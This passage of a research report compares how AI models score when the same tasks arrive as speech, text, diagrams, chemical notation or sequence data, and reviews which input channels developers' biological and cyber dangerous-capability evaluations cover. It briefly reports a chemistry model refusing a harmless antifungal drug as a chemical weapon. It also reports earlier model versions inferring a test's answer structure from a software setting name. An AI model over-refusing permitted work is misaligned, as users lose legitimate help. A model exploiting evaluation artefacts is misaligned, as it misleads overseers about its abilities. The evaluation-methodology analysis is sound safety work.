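GPT-4o's results favour the second explanation, that the models differ in ability. GPT-4o received typed questions and didn't have to speak, yet it scored only 10.4% on mathematics, about four points more than GPT-realtime, and about five points more on average. With GPT-4o as the text baseline, Lin and colleagues would have found a modest voice gap instead of an enormous one.

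VERA deliberately uses GPT-5 for the text comparison. It argues that a voice model given typed questions would still favour quick answers, and so wouldn't show the best that text can do. It also states that the study can't isolate the causal effect of the channel. VERA compares the products a company offers for voice and for text, which helps customers choose between them but doesn't show what happens when one model receives the same question in both channels.

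Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, also found that the gap between voice and text depends on which text model is the baseline. They simulated 278 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. GPT-5 completed 85% of them by text, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length, completed 54%. The best voice agent, from xAI, completed 51% with clear audio, which is 34 points below GPT-5 but 3 below GPT-4.1. On the telecom tasks, xAI's agent outscored GPT-4.1 by 58% to 34%.

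Background noise, accents and interruptions lowered the xAI agent's overall score from 51% to 38%. In the retail tasks, accents alone lowered its score by 18 points, but lowered the score of Google's agent by only one. A test that uses a single clear voice could miss this loss.

To measure the effect of the channel alone, evaluators need to give one model the same questions with the same reasoning effort, tools and instructions. They should also vary the channels for the question and the answer separately, because hearing a question and speaking an answer may each lower performance. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) describes an early test of this kind, with 1,000 questions on logic, navigation and counting. GPT-4o scored 92% with text in and text out, 74% with text in and speech out, and 66% with speech both ways. This suggests that spoken questions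 and spoken answers both lower performance. However, the 92% came from the standard GPT-4o and the 66% from its realtime version, so part of the gap may come from the difference between models.

Another approach is to compare a speech model with a pipeline that sends transcripts to the same underlying language model. Billa (2026) calls this matched-backbone testing in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* and finds that speech models behave much like such pipelines in most deployed uses, though the pipelines do better in heavy noise.

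### One model, typed and spoken

The most recent comparison of the same models on text and speech is *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026), from researchers at Nankai University and Alibaba. It uses 354 conversations in ten languages. In each conversation, the right response depends on something the user said earlier, such as an instruction or a correction. The transcripts keep the speaker's hesitations and false starts, so the text and spoken versions contain the same words. A model passes only if its response meets every requirement. The table shows average pass rates in percent, with gaps calculated before rounding.

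| Model | Transcript | Speech | Channel gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 64.0 | 32.4 | 31.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0 | 54.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.9 | 60.2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 50.0 | 6.9 |
| Doubao Seed Lite | 48.4 | 42.4 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni | 40.1 | 38.1 | 2.0 |

Of the six models, Muse-Spark scores highest on transcripts and lowest on speech. The transcript scores of the top three models differ by about 3 points, while their speech scores differ by almost 28. These differences are too large to be due to chance, but Alibaba makes the Qwen models, so another group repeating the test would be useful.

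The drop also varies by language. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 2.8 points in English and 14.7 in Chinese. People recorded the English audio, while the others were made with a speech synthesiser, which may explain part of the difference. Testing only in English could still make the model look more consistent across channels than it is.

The researchers then replaced some of the audio with transcripts that the model itself had written. For Muse-Spark and Gemini 3.1 Pro, replacing the user's earlier turns helped more than replacing the latest one. Since the model wrote the transcripts, it must have been able to make out many of the words it had failed to use, as models also could with pictures of text. But the earlier turns contain more audio than the latest one, so the difference may be due to how much audio was replaced rather than where it was in the conversation.

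Models met some requirements only with transcripts and others only with speech, so losses and gains can also cancel out and leave a small average gap.

Training can reduce the gap. In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested two older models of about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 76.2% on text and 71.3% on speech, while a version of Phi-4 scored 78.4% and 63.2%. They then trained each model by rewarding it for reasoning about a spoken question as it did about the typed one. This reduced the gaps to 1.7 and 4.0 points without changing the audio encoder.

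One type of task can account for most of the average gap between text and speech scores. In *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026), that task was a puzzle about who is lying, in which each person makes a claim about another's honesty. A Qwen model and a Phi-4 model solved 86.8% and 91.6% of these puzzles when they were written but did no better than chance when they were spoken. Without the puzzles, the Qwen model scored 1.9 points higher on speech than on text, and Phi-4's gap fell from 13.1 to 3.9 points. A prompt that made the models list the people involved raised their speech scores on the puzzles by 16.4 and 24.4 points, so poor elicitation accounted for some of the loss.

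Reasoning seems to widen the gap, as Lin and colleagues argued. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reports larger gaps on reasoning-heavy tasks for every speech model tested. But *IHBench* (Smola, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tested how models recover when a caller interrupts them, found no difference between audio and text for closed-weight models. Open-weight models did worse with audio.

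### Sounds other than speech

Audio can also carry music, traffic noise or the direction of a moving car. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers these as well as speech in 10,220 multiple-choice questions, each in six versions with different combinations of text, audio and images or video. One version might play a dog barking and ask which phrase matches it, while another might show a picture of the dog.

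Audio was the hardest channel. With written answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.6% when the question used images or video and 71.0% when it used audio. People scored 95.6% and 92.4%, so harder recordings probably explain only a small part of the model's drop. The benchmark's disparity score adds the changes in score from two substitutions of one channel for another. It was −49 when audio replaced text, −33 when audio replaced visual material, and −15 when visual material replaced text, which are average losses of about 24, 17 and 8 points per substitution.

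These figures don't measure how much performance drops when a question is spoken, because the words "dog barking" name the sound, whereas a recording leaves the model to identify it. Combining channels didn't reliably help. Adding sound to the visual material raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about one point but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's by five.

### Live voice systems in 2026

Voice systems have become much better at the simpler reasoning tests. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* now lists a top score of 99.8% on the 1,000 questions where GPT-4o's voice version scored 66% in 2024. Gemini 4 Live scores 98.3% and starts speaking after 0.39 seconds. In VERA, no voice system that responded within 1.5 seconds scored above 11%. VERA's questions are much harder, so the new scores don't show how much of the gap it found remains. Still, a fast voice system can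 clearly do some multi-step reasoning now.

The same voice model scores much higher with more reasoning effort. GPT-Realtime-2 scores 71.8% with minimal effort and 96.6% with high effort, with almost the same delay before it speaks. Google reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scores 26.8% with minimal thinking and 36.1% with high thinking on a harder test of spoken conversations. These results are better evidence for the proposed cause than VERA's comparison, because only the reasoning changes, not the model or the channel.

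Developers have found several ways to fit reasoning into a conversation. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) describes systems that reason silently while the user is still talking, and others that work out the next step while their current words are playing. OpenAI's GPT-Live passes difficult work to a separate model and keeps talking in the meantime, much like LiveAnswer. When GPT-Live launched in July, that separate model was GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026).

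The systems still differ widely on longer tasks. Artificial Analysis also runs a newer version of the customer service test, whose scores aren't comparable with those from the original. Gemini 4 Live completes 75.0% of the tasks in the newer version and GPT-Realtime-2 at its high setting completes 39.8%, although the two score within two points of each other on the simpler questions. GPT-Live completes 74.5% with Astra running in the background at medium effort, and 59.3% with the cheaper Sol at low effort.

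### What a score for one product says about another

A sibling model's text score doesn't establish what a voice product can do. GPT-5's mathematics score was almost 69 points higher than GPT-realtime's. The capabilities of a system like GPT-Live depend on which model works in the background and how much effort it uses. OpenAI plans to keep updating that model, so evaluators may learn little about GPT-Live with Astra from testing it with GPT-5.5. They should test the whole system as users receive it, and repeat the test when the background model changes.

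Developers draw inferences between related text and voice models. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), for instance, says that OpenAI did not run self-improvement evaluations on the voice models because they scored lower than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several intelligence tests. This is reasonable when the weaker scores come from the voice product itself and cover similar abilities, but a strong text model's results can't show that the related voice model is weaker.

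A weak voice score is also not an upper bound on the model's performance with text. An evaluator who tested Muse-Spark only with speech would have recorded half the score it got on transcripts, and a user could get the better performance by typing or dictating.

None of these comparisons used tasks related to weapons or cyberattacks, where speech may be a bigger handicap because exact details matter. Ray and colleagues found that voice agents often failed to record names and email addresses correctly, even when callers spelled them out. Voice agents could make similar errors with chemical names, quantities and computer commands. But ChatGPT's voice mode accepts file uploads, so a user can supply the exact details in writing and ask about them aloud. Evaluators need to test speech both on its own and combined with written files.

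## How much does performance change between symbols, data files and diagrams?

Changing the notation of a task can lower a model's score by almost 60 percentage points or make no difference. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly answered 97% of a set of graph theory questions from a grid of numbers, but only 39% from drawings of the same graphs. Gemini 3 Flash answered questions about tables equally well from marked-up text and from pictures. Leading models usually do better with symbols than with diagrams. Switching between two text formats can also change scores, sometimes by more than ten points for molecules.

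### One problem in two notations

*SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on 3,200 multiple-choice questions, each in two versions. Chess positions appeared as FEN, a line of letters and digits that lists the pieces row by row, or as a picture of the board. Molecules appeared as SMILES, a string that lists the atoms along a path, or as a structural drawing. Music appeared as ABC notation or sheet music, and graphs (points joined by lines) appeared as a matrix of 0s and 1s or a drawing. Software produced each picture from the symbols, and either version alone contained enough information to answer the question.

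A drawing of a molecule tests more than a screenshot of text does. A screenshot has the same characters in the same order as the typed question, so a model that can transcribe it then faces the same task. A drawing has no string to transcribe, and it shows each ring as a closed shape, while SMILES cuts the ring open and marks the two ends with the same digit. To convert between the two, a model must work out which atoms are joined, and many chemistry questions depend on that.

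Because the symbols count as structured data, the gap here is accuracy on notation minus accuracy on diagrams. All scores are percentages.

| Questions | GPT-5, notation | GPT-5, diagram | Claude Opus 4.1, notation | Claude Opus 4.1, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0 | 74.6 | 80.6 | 71.8 |
| Chemistry | 91.0 | 75.8 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| Music | 80.6 | 34.3 | 58.1 | 34.8 |
| Graph theory | 79.1 | 68.4 | 97.4 | 39.4 |
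| All | 80.4 | 63.2 | 82.7 | 57.8 |

Guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so neither model extracts much information from sheet music. Chess is the exception to the general pattern, since more than half of the 21 models, including GPT-5, did better with the picture of the board.

Tang and colleagues describe chemistry as roughly even too, but their figures don't support this for capable models. Only two of the 21 models did better with structural drawings than with SMILES, and both scored below 30% on SMILES, which is close to guessing. GPT-5 scored 15 points lower with drawings, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 9 points lower.

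Both models date from August 2025, so the gaps may well have shrunk since. Newer results with natural pictures can't show whether they have, because Hua and colleagues found that a model's gap on their test was unrelated to its gap on this one.

### Where the errors come from

One of the two causes Tang and colleagues give is the way tokenizers split notation. In SMILES, a lowercase "c" is one carbon atom, but a tokenizer may merge three of them into a single token. Qwen2.5-VL-72B counted 7 carbon atoms in a string that contained 11.

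There is little evidence that bad tokens cause many of the errors. When Tang and colleagues split the chess notation so that every piece had its own token, the same model's score went from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suggest that the better split helped but the model's lack of training on it cancelled out the gain, which is possible, but the experiment doesn't show it.

The second source is misread diagrams. Image encoders cut a picture into patches, and when a cut fell near where two lines of a graph crossed, models described connections that weren't there. The style of the picture mattered much less. Lower resolution, black-and-white boards and upside-down molecules changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models by at most about 3 points.

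Training may matter more than whether a model receives symbols or images. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), untuned Qwen3-VL models chose worse chess moves than random legal play, both from FEN, a text notation for board positions, and from board images. After fine-tuning on a million puzzles, a text-only Qwen3-8B solved 40.9% of the test puzzles from FEN. A vision-language model of similar size did about as well from images and failed in similar ways. An image encoder with an output layer built for chess solved 78.5% from the same images, although it went through the training puzzles eight times instead of once. The images evidently contained enough information to solve many more puzzles, and the two language models seem to have shared a weakness that had little to do with the input.

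### How many questions does a model solve in at least one form?

Tang and colleagues also report the agreement rate, which is how often a model chose the same option for both versions of a question. Claude Opus 4.1 did so 57.5% of the time. The agreement rate and the two accuracies together limit the possible values of the any-channel score, the share of questions the model solved in at least one form.

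Let b be the percentage of questions that the model gets right in both forms. Adding the two accuracies counts these questions twice, so:

any-channel score = 82.7 + 57.8 − b = 140.5 − b

The two answers agree when both are right or both are the same wrong option. So b can't be more than 57.5, and the any-channel score is at least 83.0%.

For the other limit, suppose that whenever the model was wrong in both forms, it chose the same wrong option. It was wrong in both forms on 100 − (140.5 − b) = b − 40.5 percent of the questions, and agreement can't exceed b plus this amount:

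57.5 ≤ b + (b − 40.5), so b ≥ 49.0

The any-channel score is therefore at most 91.5%. Notation alone gives 82.7%, so the diagrams add between 0.3 and 8.8 points.

Luck could explain all of that. If the model picks the same wrong option one time in three when it is wrong in both forms, as it would by chance, then b is about 53.3 and the any-channel score is about 87.2%. If the diagrams are useless on the 17.3% of questions that the model misses in notation, and it guesses, it would still get a quarter of them right, for an any-channel score of 87.0%. The two scores are almost the same, so this agreement rate is no evidence that diagrams let Claude Opus 4.1 solve anything it couldn't solve from symbols.

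The model also tends to fail on the same questions in both forms. If its successes in the two forms were unrelated, the any-channel score would be 92.7%, which is above the upper limit.

A user can also supply both forms at once. This lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score slightly, to 81.4%, but raised GPT-5's from 80.4% to 85.7%. Most of GPT-5's gain came from graph theory, where it scored 79.1% with the matrix, 68.4% with the drawing and 99.9% with both. The two smaller versions of GPT-5 gained nearly the same amount there. Perhaps one of the four graph tasks was unclear to these models from the matrix alone. A test that used one form at a time would have missed these gains.

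### Tables as text and as pictures

Leading models handle tables about equally well as text or as images. *TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 700 questions about 629 tables, each written in HTML, LaTeX and Markdown, with an image rendered from each version. These are the accuracies for HTML, in percent.

| Model | HTML text | Picture of the HTML table |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.7 | 65.4 |
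| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 54.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.4 | 46.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 47.1 | 48.6 |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 21.6 | 29.7 |

The way Ahsan and colleagues chose the questions may exaggerate GPT-5.2's small gap between text and picture scores. They made half of the set "hard", meaning that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash together had answered correctly in at most three of six attempts when given pictures. If hard questions made up less than half of the original pool, including more of them would lower these two models' picture scores more than their text scores.

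Results for questions about a table's layout were less stable and varied with the table's format and the instructions. GPT-5.2 stated the size of a table correctly 32.9% of the time from pictures of HTML tables and 80.3% of the time from pictures of the same tables in Markdown. Its score for finding the first cell rose by 83.8 points when the prompt explained that headers didn't count and that numbering started at zero. The model could evidently see the cell but was using a different convention. Both versions of a paired item need to state such conventions, or the measured gap may reflect a misunderstanding about counting.

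Some studies find that models do better with images than with text. In *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* (2025), models scored about 1% to 13% higher on average with images, but the advantage came from two of the datasets. On the others, results were similar or better with text. *Texts or Images?* (Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues, 2025) compared seven pairs of multimodal and text-only models and found that the best format depended on the size of the table and the complexity of the question. Choosing a format for each question worked about 10% better than always using both, so giving a model every available format doesn't necessarily elicit its best performance.

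Differences between text formats are mostly small:

- JSON was slightly ahead of LaTeX and Markdown in *TABQAWORLD* (2026). It repeats the column name beside every value, and models did better at looking things up but worse at calculations that run through several rows in order.
- HTML beat a form of Markdown for 7 of 11 AI agents in *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test of questions about a large document collection, though some Claude models did substantially better with Markdown.
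- Across five models, the Markdown-based format proposed in *LTEM* (2026) was about as accurate as HTML. Refusals were negligible, at 0.30% for HTML and 0.22% for plain comma-separated values.

### Molecules under different names

Text format matters much more for molecules. In *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) compared SMILES and systematic chemical names with MolJSON, their own format, which lists the atoms and the bonds between them. One task tested reading by asking for the number of bonds on the shortest path between two marked atoms in each of 2,919 molecules. Another tested writing by asking for a molecule that met a set of structural conditions. GPT-5, with low reasoning effort and no tools, had these accuracies in percent.

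| Task | SMILES | Chemical name | MolJSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: count the bonds | 92.2 | 82.7 | 98.5 |
| Writing: meet the conditions | 64.0 | 76.3 | 95.3 |

GPT-5 is older than MolJSON, so familiarity with the format can't explain the advantage. The model used about 1,000 tokens per reading question with MolJSON and 1,850 with SMILES. Runcie and colleagues think the model uses the extra tokens to rebuild the structure from the SMILES string before it starts counting.

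Performance differs more between formats when models write them than when they read them. When GPT-5 translated SMILES strings, it produced the right molecule 92.3% of the time in MolJSON but only 43.5% of the time as a chemical name. It often read the molecule correctly but failed to name it. The answer format isn't part of the input channel, but it can hide how well a model read the input, so a comparison of channels should use the same easy-to-write answer format throughout.

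MolJSON suits these tasks because they are all about which atoms are connected. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) tested nine notations on eight tasks with 16 models, and no notation was best throughout. MolJSON and CML, an older format that also lists atoms and bonds, did best at telling similar structures apart. On one kind of counting question, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 81% with SMILES and 98% with CML. But chemical names were best or joint best for all 16 models at matching molecules to written descriptions, and SMILES was best for recognising electric charge.

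Chemistry training can make a model depend on one notation. ChemDFM-R, a model specialised for chemistry, wrote valid molecules 97.6% of the time in SMILES and never in CML or MolJSON. Fine-tuning a model on SMILES to bring out its chemical ability may damage that ability in other formats. At least one failure in the study was a refusal rather than a lack of skill. Ether0, another specialised model, mistook an antifungal drug for a chemical weapon and refused to continue.

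In *MolReps*, Deng and Morris (2026) show that fine-tuning can appear to close the gap between notations when it hasn't. They trained two small Qwen models to convert between ten representations of 200 molecules, including drawings for the model that accepts images. When tested on new conversions of the same molecules, the share of valid answers that matched the right molecule rose from 4.0% to 75.1% for the text-only model and from 7.1% to 73.1% for the image model. On 20 unfamiliar molecules, the share fell from 3.9% to 3.1% for the text-only model and from 6.4% to 2.3% for the image model, because the models had mostly learned the training molecules rather than how to convert between notations. Evaluators who fine-tune on paired items should therefore keep every version of a test item out of training.

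### Biological sequences

For current models, it makes little difference whether a DNA sequence is in the prompt or in a file. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) asked 400 questions about sequences, such as how to design the short primers used to copy a stretch of DNA. Scores were slightly higher with the sequence in the prompt. In separate cloning tasks, where sequences were often 3,000 letters or longer, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with files when they also had tools. This evidence is weak because there were only 14 such tasks.

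Tools affected scores more than the form of delivery did. Giving models tools raised their scores substantially and narrowed the gaps between them, probably mainly because the models could run code. All the models did very badly when they had to find the sequence themselves. GPT-5.2 Pro's low score with files is weak evidence of the model's ability, because its developer interface didn't accept the file types. Developers who use sequences in their own biological design tests could also mistake a limit of the interface for a limit of the model.

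The difference is much larger when software interprets the sequence first. *Lost in Tokenization* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about the function, pathway and location of proteins. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.3 out of 100 with the raw sequence and 87.2 with written notes in place of the sequence, while GPT-5 scored 39.8 and 75.8. The notes came from database searches and included the known functions of similar proteins, so these aren't paired items and the gap mostly measures the value of the search. It still suggests that a test with raw sequences and no tools will badly underestimate a model that can run such searches itself.

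Zhuang and colleagues also conclude that raw sequences act as noise when a model already has the notes. All three specialised models they tested got worse when given the sequences as well as the notes, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 improved by about a point.

### Tasks with no natural text version

Notation records features that people have already agreed are important. Chess has only a few, and FEN, the standard notation for chess positions, records all of them, including castling rights, which a picture of the board can't show. There is no agreed list for a photo of a failed cell culture, so a written description may omit an important smudge or give away the answer by mentioning it.

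*MMTABREAL* (2025) shows both problems in tests using tables that contain pictures. Among the methods that kept some of the pictures' content, replacing the pictures with captions helped models least, because the captions were written without the question in mind and left out details such as small icons and chart scales. Replacing each picture with the name of what it showed helped most, because the models no longer had to recognise it. The version with captions is harder than the original and the version with names is easier, so neither can be fairly compared with it.

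Some test writers deliberately avoid text versions. For the figure questions in LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues told the experts to write questions that a reader could answer from a paper's figure but not from the rest of the paper.

A task with no faithful text version has no text score, and counting it as zero distorts the results. In an invented set of 100 laboratory tasks, all have images and 60 also have a faithful text version. A model solves 45 of those 60 as text and 40 as images, and it solves 20 of the other 40. It therefore scores 75% on the text test and 60% on the image test, an apparent gap of 15 points. On the 60 tasks with both versions, the true channel gap is only about 8 points. The text test also leaves out 20 tasks that the model can do.

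Evaluators also cannot assume that the 8-point gap would hold for the other 40 tasks, because the items that convert well into words are probably those where the picture mattered least.

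## Which input channels do current dangerous capability evaluations cover?

Developers' published tests for biological risk give models typed text, some images and many kinds of sequence data. Their cybersecurity tests give models source code and compiled programs. Spoken tasks are very rare. Most of the evidence about images comes from one set of questions, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and some developers use only the VCT questions that need no images.

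### What three developers report

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. The table below draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first open-weight model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's biological tests used Mythos 5.1. "Not reported" means the developer describes no such test, though it may have run one.

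| Risk domain and developer | Typed text | Images | Structured data | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI | Three sets of laboratory troubleshooting questions, and part of the VCT | Part of the VCT | Protein sequences, genomes, mutation data, protein structure files | Not reported |
| Biology, Anthropic | Two long virology tasks, and part of the VCT | Part of the VCT | RNA, DNA and protein sequences | Not reported |
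| Biology, Reflection | Four sets of knowledge questions, including the text part of the VCT | Not reported | DNA sequences | Not reported |
| Chemistry, OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The last row is empty because OpenAI puts chemical and biological weapons in one category and uses its biology tests as the indicator for both, on the grounds that a biological attack could be more severe. Anthropic asked chemistry experts to work with its model and rate its help. Two rated it the same as the earlier Mythos 5 and a third gave it zero, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they typed their questions or uploaded files. Neither company reports a weapons-related test that supplies molecules in chemical notation. This gap is notable because models' scores on ordinary chemistry questions can change by more than ten points depending on the notation.

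ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test that both companies use, tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a JavaScript engine into working attacks. The model receives the engine's source code and change history, a short description of the bug, the patch that fixed it, and compiled versions from before and after the patch. It reads these with ordinary developers' tools. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. The test includes no images or speech, but this probably leaves out little, since software attackers work mostly with code.

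Exercises with human participants could cover more channels than question sets do, because participants can attach anything the product accepts, provided they have something to attach. In Reflection's trial, 20 people without a science background had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a virus. They had no access to a laboratory, so they had no failed experiments to photograph. Anthropic's equivalent exercise, in which biologists planned a defence against a crop disease, also involved no laboratory work. Such trials are weak evidence about image inputs, even when the product accepts images.

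The product used to access a model can also hinder teams in an evaluation. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic found that teams had significant operational problems (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Anthropic attributed these partly to particular product interfaces and tools rather than to the model's ability.

### How the VCT works

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety developed the VCT. Virologists who had or were pursuing PhDs wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each question describes a detailed laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and then lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The questions concern practical laboratory work and exclude explicitly hazardous material.

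This makes the test hard to pass by guessing. A question with k statements has 2ᵏ possible selections, so a random selection is right 1 time in 16 with four statements and about 1 time in 1,000 with ten. SecureBio gave the test to 36 virologists, whose average accuracy was 22.1%. OpenAI treats a score of 31%, roughly that of an expert at the 80th percentile, as a sign that a model may need stronger protections.

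The low expert score comes partly from all-or-nothing scoring. If someone judges each of a question's k statements correctly with probability p, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is pᵏ. With six statements, an expert who is right about each one 78% of the time would score about 22%, and a model that is right 91% of the time would score about 57%, which is close to the best current results.

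The same arithmetic magnifies any weakness with images. If a model that judges 91% of statements correctly fell to 88% when it had to interpret a photo, its VCT score would drop from 57% to 46%. Real judgements about one scenario aren't independent, so the true effect is probably smaller. Still, a gap of a few points on ordinary multiple-choice questions could mean a much larger gap on the VCT.

SecureBio released a second version, VCT-v2, in July 2026. It has 279 questions, of which 172 need an image and 107 don't. A developer that runs the test without images therefore skips 62% of the questions.

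### Full scores and text-only scores

The published results for the newest models seem close together, but they come from different sets of questions and treat refusals differently.

| Model and tester | Questions | Score (%) | Refused questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, OpenAI | Original VCT | 55.8 | Counted as wrong |
| Astra, SecureBio | Original VCT | 57.8 | Left out |
| Astra, SecureBio | VCT-v2 | 57.7 | Left out |
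| Mythos 5.1, Anthropic | VCT, updated set-up | 58 | Reduced by using a helpful-only model for several tests in this group |
| Beam, Reflection | Text-only part of VCT-v2 | 52.0 | Counted as wrong |

The differences between Astra and Mythos 5.1 are too small to be meaningful, because a score near 57% on 322 questions has a margin of error of about 5 points. The testing software also affects scores. Anthropic recently updated its version of the VCT so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Opus 5 scored 0.59 with the old version and 0.55 with the new one, while Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic reasonably doesn't consider these changes meaningful, but they are as large as some of the channel gaps evaluators might want to detect.

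Beam's 52% can't go on the same scale because, as Reflection itself warns, it applies only to the text questions and isn't a score for the complete test. Beam's score over all 279 questions would be 20% if it got every image question wrong and 82% if it got every one right. Both extremes are implausible, but the text score alone doesn't rule out either.

Evaluators can have good reasons to use only the text questions. OpenAI's earlier gpt-oss models, for example, accept only text, so they can't take the other questions in their original form. The text score then covers the input the model can receive directly, but not cases where a user describes the photo in words or has another model describe it.

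Leaving out the images may matter less for comparing Beam with experts than for comparing it with other models. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only part of VCT-v2, far below Beam, and Beam's performance on images would not change that result. But Reflection based its release decision on a comparison with other open-weight models, and judged that Beam added no material risk to what those models already make possible. On the text questions, Beam tied for third among 13 models, 4.4 points behind the leader. That ranking could change on the full test if the models differ in how well they handle images.

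### Why the two parts of the VCT don't measure a channel gap

VCT-v2 has 107 text questions and 172 image questions, but a difference between a model's scores on the two parts could have causes other than the input channel. If a model scored 60% on the text questions and 50% on the image questions, it might handle images badly, or the image questions might concern harder experiments or have more statements to judge.

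The reactor operators' exams had the same problem. Only paired items would settle it, and none of the three developers reports any for biology.

If virologists also scored 10 points lower on the image questions, harder questions would be the more likely explanation. This would be only a rough check, because a virologist who has looked at thousands of cell cultures may find a photo easier than a calculation, while the model may do better on the calculation. The published expert averages don't allow even this check, because 22.1% is for the whole original test and 21.1% is for the text part of the new one.

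The VCT's image questions also pair each picture with a typed scenario and statements. In Sun and colleagues' tests, this kind of mixture could lower a model's score by itself. An evaluator who saw a low score on these questions wouldn't know whether the model had misread the picture or had trouble combining it with the text.

The full test measures whether a model can solve realistic problems that include images. This is more useful for judging the risk than a channel gap would be, but the test can't show how much the images contributed to the result.

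### Tests that supply sequences and other data

OpenAI and Anthropic use different input channels for different levels of danger. OpenAI's High level covers helping novices create known threats, and all four of its biology tests use questions in text or in text with images. The Critical level covers helping experts create new threats or completing the whole process without people, and in all four of its current tests the model makes predictions from biological data. Anthropic similarly uses the VCT for its lower threshold and sequence tests for its higher one. However, it also uses a DNA design test for the lower threshold, and it relies heavily on expert judgement for both.

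The evidence that Astra falls short of Critical in biology comes largely from tests that use structured data. If OpenAI had supplied that data in a form the model handled badly, the scores for the most dangerous capability would be too low.

Each company has a test involving adeno-associated virus (AAV), a harmless virus used in gene therapy to carry genes into cells. Many changes to the sequence of its protein shell, or capsid, stop the capsid from assembling and packaging its cargo properly. The model has to predict how altered capsids will behave. A model that does this well could reduce trial and error in the laboratory, for medicine or for misuse. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, worked on both tests, but the tests differ considerably.

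| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with known results | 5,000 sequences | None for the test sequences |
| Sequences to predict | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Internet access | Yes | No |
| Measure | Rank correlation with the measured results | How often a working capsid ranks above a failing one |
| Level that counts as notable | 0.600 | Better than a simple use of ESM-2 |

ESM-2 is an open-weight model trained on protein sequences. In OpenAI's test, Astra scores 0.528, which is above ESM-2's 0.288 but below OpenAI's threshold. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's threshold, but it isn't necessarily better than Astra, because Astra would also have passed if OpenAI had only required a higher score than ESM-2's.

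Anthropic ran its test with several sets of resources. In one, the AI model had no protein model or training data, so it had to rely on its existing knowledge of biology. In others, it could use ESM-2 or train a protein model on public sequences. This is close to a good test of elicitation, because the capsids stay the same while the resources vary. A similar design could vary the form of the capsid data instead.

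In another of Anthropic's tests, the model receives RNA sequences with a numerical score for each and isn't told what the score measures. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 people whom Dyno had tested, mostly specialists in machine learning and biology. The model beat the 90th-percentile human score on prediction and the 75th on design.

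OpenAI's other three Critical tests use unpublished laboratory results, so the model can't have memorised the answers. OpenAI ran the tests on the released model and on a helpful-only version.

| Task | Data supplied | Astra | Helpful-only version | OpenAI's provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of single changes to a human protein | Results for about half of 411 variants | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
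| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | Virus and receptor pairings | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Mutations in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | Genomes and lists of mutations seen so far | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

In most of these tests the model works in a software environment where it can write and run programs, so it doesn't need to read thousands of sequences one letter at a time. Its score therefore depends on both how well it analyses data and what it knows about biology. This setup is realistic for an expert with a computer, but it doesn't show how well the model would interpret one sequence pasted into a chat.

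OpenAI is also retiring the only biology test that the Astra card describes as supplying protein structure files. The model saw five candidate proteins and had to find the one that would bind to a target. Astra scored 0%, compared with 7.6% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is dropping the test partly because some earlier versions of the model inferred from the name of a setting in the testing software that there was only one right answer. That is a good reason to retire it, but OpenAI doesn't describe any of the replacements as supplying structure files.

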